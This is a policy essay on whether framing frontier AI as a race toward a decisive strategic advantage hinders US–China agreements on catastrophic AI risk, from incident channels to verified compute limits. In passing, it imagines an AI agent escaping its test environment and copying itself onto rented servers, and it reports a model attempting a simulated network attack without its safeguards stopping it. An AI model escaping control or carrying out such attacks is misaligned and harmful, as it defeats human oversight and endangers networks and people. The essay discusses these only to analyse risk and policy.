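# Race framing of frontier AI and the prospects for US–China agreements on catastrophic AI risk

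## What the United States and China might agree on

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete for users and engineers, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping opened a dialogue channel on the dangers of AI. Such talks could lead to anything from a telephone line to a limit on the size of the systems that either country may build. Many people in Washington describe AI development as a race with a finish line, whose winner gains a lasting advantage.

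### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A model at the frontier in spring can be ordinary by winter, so a rule about "frontier models" will cover a different set of systems a year after it is signed. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the public rankings. The highest-ranked Chinese model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the startup Moonshot.

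Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it behaves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can download the model, run it and alter it, and Moonshot cannot take it back. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models.

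Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in chips. Because chips differ greatly, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed on low-precision arithmetic by the H100's. By this measure, an Ascend 910C from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, equals about 0.76 H100s, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each equal about 2.5.

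*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. By early 2025, the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Many proposals for limiting AI focus on compute because satellites can photograph the data centers that train these models, while a trained model fits on a stack of hard drives.

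### Whom the risks would hurt

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. Such a catastrophe could result from misuse of AI, AI acting against its operators, or a war over AI. Each would harm different people, and a government has more reason to bargain over a danger it shares with the other country.

Misuse by governments differs from misuse by terrorists and criminals. If a government uses AI to wreck its rival's power grid, the rival suffers and the attacker, barring retaliation, does not. Terrorists and criminals can take a tool from either country and use it against either. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) argues that models built "in San Francisco or Shenzhen" can do catastrophic harm anywhere.

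Some direct evidence supports Singer's point. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-guarded bank would be much harder to attack. But Moonshot has since published the model's weights, and criminals can use them against a bank in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago.

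Loss of control means AI systems pursuing ends their developers did not intend, in ways people cannot correct. It threatens both countries, and the one that built the system would probably be hit first, because the system starts out on its developer's machines. Analysts interviewed for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) agreed that an extinction-level event would devastate both powers but disagreed about how likely one is. The article also mentions a safety researcher at Anthropic who estimated a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, though this is one person's judgment and nobody has a way to measure such a probability.

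War over AI differs from the other risks because it depends less on what AI can do than on what governments believe it can do. A government convinced that its rival was months away from a lead it could never close might bomb the rival's data centers, and the fighting that followed would hurt both sides even if the belief was wrong.

The United States and China share most of the catastrophic risk from AI, with the large exception of deliberate attack by a state, but shared risk alone does not produce a treaty. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also proclaimed the value of AI for global competition.

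### Four kinds of agreement

Kreps was talking specifically about aggressive action. Singer wants the two governments to talk about testing, but would reject any deal that trades American chips for Chinese safety promises, and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". These positions are consistent because "an agreement with China" can mean at least four things, which differ greatly in how much each government has to reveal and give up.

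The least demanding agreement is an **incident channel**, an agreed line on which one government warns the other about a serious AI event. For example, an AI agent at a company in Hangzhou might break out of its test environment and start copying itself onto rented servers in Virginia. A duty officer in Beijing would call Washington, explain that this is an accident and not an attack, and read out the addresses to block. China would have admitted an embarrassing failure and revealed that one of its companies has an agent capable of this. But it would not have accepted any limits on AI development, and the company could resume work the next day.

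A **red line** is a use or capability that both sides declare unacceptable, whether or not anyone checks compliance. For example, the two presidents might announce that neither country will let a company release a model able to talk an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Neither side has to open a laboratory or hand over documents, so a red line arguably exposes fewer secrets than the incident channel. It ranks higher because each government gives up an option. How much of a sacrifice that is depends on whether either government wanted the option. Neither wants to help people make pandemic viruses, so that promise would be a small sacrifice. A promise never to use AI against the other side's power grid would be a real sacrifice for both militaries, and it would be harder to believe.

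Under a **testing agreement**, governments share, align or jointly run tests for dangerous capabilities or behavior. For example, CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory could agree on one simulated network attack. Each would run it on its own country's new models before release and tell the other how many steps the models completed. Each side would then learn roughly how well the other's models can hack, and something about how the other tests them. Singer would keep such exchanges narrow. Singer would let the two sides compare ways of organizing "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. But they should not share prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist biology that would make a weapon easier to build.

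The exchange would be slightly uneven, because giving each side the same view of the other's models would require the Americans to give up more secrecy. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking permission, but Chinese officials cannot do that with Claude. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models for comparison with Kimi K3, the models' safeguards were switched off, which outsiders cannot simply arrange for themselves.

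The most demanding kind is a **verified limit**, a cap or ban on AI development that each side can check the other is keeping. Imagine a rule that neither country may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations before 2030, with monitors at every large data center. Some arithmetic shows what this would involve. The chips at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Reaching the cap there would take

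10²⁷ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6.3 million seconds,

or 72 days with every chip running flat out. The largest American site has about 14 times the capacity and would get there in about five days. (Real training runs take longer, because chips never work at their peak speed for weeks on end.) The same number on paper would thus bind the better-equipped country much sooner. And both countries would have to show a rival where their biggest machines are and at least something of what runs on them, which no incident channel or red line requires.

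### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

In the most recent public comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best American models. For each open-weight model, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads among models that anyone can download.

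The 93-day figure depends on when the lag is measured, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. On November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, it was only 64 days. Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models and any models that laboratories in either country have built but not released.

Still, the gap has narrowed. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model at the time, was about eight months behind. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until Kimi K3 came out in July and beat the best American models at one kind of programming test.

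The headline of that Axios article overstated the case, at least for hacking, which bears more directly on catastrophe than web design does. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also checked whether models could turn 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser into attacks that take over the target completely. Kimi K3 did so for none of them, and the strongest American models for 20 on average. These tests were preliminary, and the gap in hacking may have shrunk since, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a later model. The gap was already shrinking. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that UK AISI found two earlier Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

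The gap in computing capacity is far larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the data center has the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye based the estimate on Huawei's chip sales and on how much electricity the buildings could use, which they worked out by counting the cooling units on the roofs in satellite photographs. Their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

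Horinger is not China, of course, and Colossus 2 is not the United States. Cottier and Bye looked for larger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a country can spread its chips over many buildings. Other comparisons give quite different ratios:

| What is compared | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site against one of China's largest, November 2026 | about 14 | 1 |
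| Yearly compute output, Nvidia against Huawei, 2026 | about 25 | 1 |
| Share of the world's AI supercomputer performance, early 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Power capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts |

The chip output ratio, from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), overstates the national gap to the extent that Chinese companies obtain Nvidia chips. The supercomputer shares, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, are nearly two years old. The power figures, from the research firm SemiAnalysis's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), cover every kind of data center, including those that do no AI work. Together, these figures suggest that China has plenty of electricity and buildings but is short of good chips to put in them, in large part because of American export controls. The shortage will probably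 not end soon, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of it in 2028, the company's output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

An American official could read these figures as showing a lead in models that one good Chinese release could erase, resting on a lead in chips that should last for years. How the official responds depends on what they think the lead is for. In September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Someone who takes this literally believes that frontier AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large and lasting that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Such a person would understandably turn down a verified limit, since even a short delay might lose them everything, but would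 have less obvious reason to refuse a hotline. The questions are whether treating frontier capability as decisive makes all four kinds of agreement harder to reach or only some, and whether the obstacle in those cases is what a government would have to reveal, what it would have to give up, or its expectation that the other side will cheat.

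## The claim that frontier AI is a decisive strategic asset

### What would count as decisive

Discussions usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts that definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter one, in which the holder can also keep its position indefinitely. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers a military test. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he writes that a state has the advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

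Country A has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get its way against every rival, even on matters over which the rival would risk nuclear war, without suffering damage that A's leaders would find unacceptable. The rival must also have no prospect of catching up.

This is a very high bar. The United States does not clear it today even against North Korea, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet Washington can neither depose the Kim regime nor make it stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction of nuclear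 risk. The weaker side can win this auction by accepting more risk, and it will do so if it cares more about what is at stake.

People often say "decisive" when they mean something much smaller, such as a general technological lead. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that America's conventional forces are far superior, but American leverage over Russia still has firm limits.

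Economic gains are different, because a country can get them by adopting AI widely without leading in its development, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap*. If Chinese factories adopt last year's models faster than American factories adopt this year's, China could profit more from AI even if its best models trail America's.

A temporary military edge is the hardest of these to distinguish from a decisive one. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean, but that edge faded. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 was a much bigger edge, and it lasted four years. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom, thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities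 before Moscow had a bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle that dispute, but the case does show how a temporary edge could become a lasting one. The holder has to use it to disarm or conquer the rival before the edge disappears, which the United States chose not to do. Anyone who says that a short lead in AI would be decisive is therefore also assuming something about what the leader would be willing to do with it.

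### Who makes the claim, and what it assumes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this claim in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that countries with superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would completely dominate those without it, and that America therefore had to develop it first. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work.

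Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a race to AGI. The first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The Pentagon would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

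The Commission's stated reasoning is much more modest than Aschenbrenner's, though. The summary says that leading in key technologies would shift the balance of power toward the leader and make it richer for decades. It discusses AI there alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and nobody expects the leading battery maker to disarm Russia. This is an argument for wanting a technological lead, which is a perfectly good thing to want. A crash program to reach one particular capability first makes more sense if Aschenbrenner is right, and for that, five things have to be true:

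1. Once AI can do AI research, AI improves very fast.
2. A country that gets there slightly ahead therefore ends up far ahead.
3. It converts the lead into military power before rivals catch up.
4. That military power defeats nuclear deterrence.
5. The country keeps control of its AI throughout.

Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 17%. At 90% per step, the figure is 59%. So people who disagree only mildly about each premise can end up far apart on the conclusion.

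### When AI does the research

A developer whose AI can do a researcher's job can run as many copies as it has chips for. The copies find better ways of training AI, the next model is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. Aschenbrenner expected this to produce vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

Whether the cycle takes off or peters out depends on how large each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose a first improvement of size 1 helps the AI find another of size *r*, which leads to another of size *r*², and so on. The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5, and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, at least until chips or electricity run out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite skeptics who think returns diminish, because each further gain takes more computing power and data than the last. The reply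 is that AI may find algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

Recent evidence has strengthened this premise more than the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that the early stages of the cycle are arguably already visible, because coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. They are critics of racing, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate. Beyond coding, OpenAI has used its models to make discoveries in mathematics and physics.

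Still, AI could play a crucial role in engineering whether *r* is 0.5 or 1.5. If coding takes half of a research team's time and agents make it ten times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long as before, which is a speedup of only about 1.8 times. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run on scarce chips, then limits further gains until AI speeds that up too.

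### From a small lead to a large one

Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If so, research would run ten times as fast as now, and a rival one year behind would lag by the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a lead of two or three years would open a gap of that size, so this part of the argument is consistent. But Aschenbrenner also thinks that "mere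 months" could be decisive. Six months at that speed would yield only five years' worth of technology. For six months to yield 20 or 30 years' worth, research would have to run at 40 to 60 times its normal speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best American models by 93 days in early December, which would come to about two and a half years at the tenfold speed.

(In fairness, Aschenbrenner's argument about months does not depend on building better tanks. He is thinking of months in which AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman, and of superhuman hacking as the weapon.)

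The objection is that the countries behind the leader also keep advancing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of capability would let a country dominate a rival one level below. If capability grows in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Catching up is also usually cheaper than leading. A follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's weights. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited estimates that put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level can stop a determined major power.

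Aschenbrenner also warned about spies. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can hardly score the forecast, because successful espionage usually stays secret. But it is in tension with the rest of the case, since a race mostly speeds up both sides if secrets leak that easily. Aschenbrenner proposed locking down the laboratories to prevent this.

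Theft would not close the whole gap, however. Once AI does the research, progress depends on how many copies a country can run, and Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 is about 25 times Huawei's. Even if China stole the best American model on the day it was finished, it could run far fewer copies. The American lead in chips therefore supports this premise better than the American lead in models, which has shrunk to about three months. The shrinking lead is only weak evidence against the premise, because the premise is about what happens after AI has taken over the research.

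### From models to weapons

The lead also belongs to companies at first. A government would have to buy or take over what they built and then turn it into equipment that soldiers can use. Aschenbrenner expected automated factories to produce billions of drones and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more careful version of this claim that doesn't depend on progress in robotics. Much of the cost of a missile or a satellite is office work (design, testing, contracts and compliance). Pimpale found from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. AI could do most of this work, and Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s it could cut the cost of developing and making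 military hardware by a factor of ten.

The companies' accounts do not quite support Pimpale's tenfold reduction in hardware costs. Even if research, administration and sales cost nothing, production would still cost 31% to 51% of what the companies spend now, making hardware two or three times cheaper. For a factor of ten, production costs, which include welders, metal and launch crews, would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale's partial answer is that bought-in parts are expensive for the same reasons. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He also expects larger savings on defense products, because of their paperwork and the premium for staff with security clearances. A factor of three to five seems easier to defend than ten, and even that would change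 what a military can afford.

Fearon doubts that cost is the main obstacle. Even if an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions of design and process, and get a military to reorganize itself around the result. Those people have different goals and knowledge, and a better idea would not make them agree. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country is best at overhauling its defense industry, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

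That should worry an American who is relying on a lead in models. Aschenbrenner himself observed that in a decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Recent evidence has done little to strengthen or weaken this premise. It shows that AI agents can speed up work done on a computer, but the doubt is about whether AI can speed up everything else.

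### Nuclear deterrence

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and they have built their forces to survive an attack. Deterrence depends on this second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unbearable damage on the attacker. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on the 80,000 Hours podcast, described three ways a state could eliminate a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications the rival's leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fires.

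Pimpale thinks that a country with a large AI lead could combine several technologies to defeat a rival's submarines and missiles. Radar satellites can, in some conditions, see a moving submarine's wake on the surface. Laser satellites could find submarines as deep as 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The radar satellites would also find the trucks that carry Chinese and Russian missiles, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived an attack. No law of physics rules this out, but cost has been the obstacle because defenders have had to spend more than attackers. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still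 cost $1 million, the defender has the advantage, and the rival cannot overcome it by building more missiles.

Fearon's essay mostly lists what the rival would do instead. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more rigorously and send orders using random codes printed on paper. It could use more decoys and choose routes and hiding places with physical randomness, which no intelligence can predict. It could even move its submarines into a lake. Fearon passes on the suggestion that China could use Lake Qinghai and Russia could use Lake Baikal. If missiles stopped getting through, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities the way gangs smuggle drugs. Russia seems to have started looking for alternatives to missiles already. American missile defense apparently helped persuade it to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile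 shield can stop.

Several of these countermeasures are cheap, which weakens Pimpale's argument about cost. A new missile silo is expensive, but Winter-Levy also mentions playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, which forces a hunter to chase each decoy as if it were real. The argument depends on the cost of hiding relative to the cost of finding, and nobody knows how AI will change that, since it can help with both. Some countermeasures, such as nuclear powers hiding bombs in each other's ports, would preserve deterrence but make the world much more dangerous, as Fearon more or less concedes.

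The attacker also needs to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 missiles, each in a separate place, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If interceptors then have a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile, the probability that nothing gets through rises to about 90%. That still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a podcast summary, even a strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do the United States unacceptable damage.

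The 99% figure would have to come from a simulation, because nobody can rehearse a strike on China's entire nuclear force. The simulation would depend on guesses about Chinese equipment and procedures, and China has every reason to mislead others about both. Fearon counts the lack of any real-world test among the obstacles to a first strike. That obstacle would remain even if the attacker's AI were extremely good, because the president would still have to risk several cities on a number that nobody could check.

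Fearon does not prove that an AI could never do it. He says that if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, such as brainwashing a country's leaders from a distance, no defense is possible and there is nothing left to discuss. His countermeasures also take time. They look strong against Pimpale's satellites, which would go up over several years in plain view, and weaker against a rival that leaps ahead within months. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the picture. So this premise depends heavily on the first two. Recent evidence hardly affects it, because a model's skill at writing code or proving theorems is little evidence of whether anyone can find every submarine at once.

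According to a LawAI commentary, winning the race to AGI would not let a country rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and AGI that did threaten deterrence would endanger everyone, no matter who won.

### Keeping control of the system

A country that loses control of its AI gains no strategic advantage from it. Aschenbrenner took this risk seriously. He thought that making superhuman AI follow human intentions would be hard but probably achievable. He also thought a comfortable lead would help, because the leader could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe.

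Six months is about twice the current American lead in public models. A developer that paused for that long today would fall behind a rival that kept going, unless it had much better models in reserve. Aschenbrenner would answer that this is why America needs a bigger lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that faster AI progress makes it easier to pull far ahead while leaving less time to notice that a system is pursuing the wrong goals. Evidence for the first premise therefore tends to weaken this one.

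Evidence since 2024 also points that way. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of how the forecasts have fared, finds that research on deceptive behavior by AI systems has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. His forecasts about computing and energy have held up better. Of the five premises, recent evidence has most clearly damaged the one about control, though it does not show that control is impossible.

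### Two hard cases

Suppose one country's models are six months ahead of its rival's, and the two have equal factories, chips and nuclear forces. At the present pace of progress, the leader has only a technological advantage, because the rival will have equally good models before the leader could finish even one new submarine-hunting satellite. If progress were ten times faster, the lead would be worth five years of research at today's pace, but the leader's factories would be no bigger than its rival's, and in six months they could build only a little of what the AI had designed. The rival's second-strike capability would survive. The outcome would differ only if research ran so fast that six months was worth decades, or if the leader had a weapon that needed no factory.

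Cyberattack is the obvious candidate, since a new way of breaking into a network can be used the day it is found. Suppose one country could get into almost any computer connected to the internet, and its rival, equal in everything else, could not. The leader could black out cities, empty banks and blind an army, but it probably could not dictate terms to a nuclear power on matters of survival, because its rival would still have missiles and could answer the blackout with nuclear threats. To prevent that, the leader would have to disable the nuclear forces themselves, which are already largely separate from outside networks. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even after an attack has cut off their leaders. Fearon adds that command networks would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or a change of government before the defender recovered.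 Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, though an attack might confuse or delay it.

The tests in which American models beat Kimi K3 at hacking an undefended, simulated network do not come close to this.

A lead in cyberattack alone therefore doesn't meet the definition, but it could be a large temporary advantage. Fearon grants that a country able to disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own could fight far better for a while with conventional weapons. That might decide a war over Taiwan, but the United States and China could still destroy each other's cities. Such an advantage would also be very hard to detect in advance. A nuclear test produces seismic waves that other countries can detect, but a government that fears its rival has penetrated its command network may have no way to find out.

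## Whether the two countries are in the same race

If the US and Chinese governments both believed that AI could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, they would behave much as if it could, even if they were wrong. So it matters what each government thinks it is competing for. The phrase "AI race" does little to clarify this, because people use it for at least three different claims.

The weakest version of the claim that the United States and China are in a race is that they compete in AI. This competition has no end point, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. A stronger version is that each country is trying to reach superintelligence before the other. This resembles Amundsen and Scott's race to the South Pole in 1911. Only one of them could be first, but Norway's victory gave it no power over Britain. The strongest version is that both governments believe the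 first to reach superintelligence wins permanently.

People who describe AI as a race often show only that the two countries are competing, then argue as if they had shown that the leader will dominate permanently. The difference matters for agreements. Competing airlines share reports of near misses, but they would have much less reason to if they expected the busiest airline to gain a permanent monopoly.

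### What Washington means by winning

American officials openly say they are competing, and what they want is market share. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and its first line describes a race "to achieve global dominance in AI", but its details are mostly about business. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, the plan calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

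Officials under President Joe Biden came much closer to the strongest claim. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI turned into a worry that China would get to AGI first. Liu writes that after the release of ChatGPT, many people in Washington came to think that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently.

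Trump's own statements are harder to interpret. In September, while playing down calls to slow AI development, he said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues quote this slogan as a sign of the race narrative, but it could express the strongest claim or be a tautology. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports this remark and also quotes Trump's worry that superintelligence "may be too super".

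Trump doesn't seem to have changed his mind here. He also talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" in May, on the way home from Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He seems to talk about guardrails after meeting Xi and about winning when somebody wants to slow American companies down. The two messages are also compatible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance".

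(Official American references to "super intelligence" are no evidence of a race to build it. Since September that has been the administration's word for AI in general, and according to the White House, ABC News reports, China agreed to use it too.)

Washington's chip sales are better evidence of what it believes than its slogans are. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so each company could have bought nearly as much computing power as Huawei's whole Horinger site has. It would be strange for a government to allow this if it thought computing power would soon decide who rules the world. The American government as a whole is therefore clearly competing, but it does not consistently act on the belief, which some past and present officials have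 held, that the winner will win for good.

### What Beijing is trying to do

China's leaders also think competitively about AI, so the weakest form of the race claim is true of both countries. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, as translated in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). The Chinese phrase, which leaders use about many industries, could also be translated as "seize the initiative and gain an edge". In an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), Zhou Li writes that every major country sees AI as a key to the commanding heights of future development.

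There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first. Its main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council released in August 2025, aims to get factories, public services and scientists to use AI, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Liu points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, a technology in which no country gained a permanent lead.

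Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks this reading covers only half of China's strategy. He argues that the Chinese government treats adoption and frontier research as a single project, in which adoption funds the research and the research frees China from foreign technology. Several government initiatives support his view. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020, the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai followed in 2025 with a program that divided AGI into subfields.

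This evidence shows that Chinese officials pay attention to AGI, but it falls well short of showing a national race to superintelligence. Much of Johnson's case depends on treating "general large models" and "intelligent agents" in industrial plans as steps toward AGI, and he grants that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term. Some of the local initiatives are also modest, such as a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of general AI, which drew 120 companies.

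It is hard to tell whether China is pursuing AGI partly because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this ambiguity has become a less convincing reason to dismiss Chinese references to AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore pathways toward" AGI and mentions general-purpose large models separately, so the planners apparently distinguish the two. But the plan's executive summary does not mention the goal, and Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The promise to explore AGI fits a government that wants to keep the option open.

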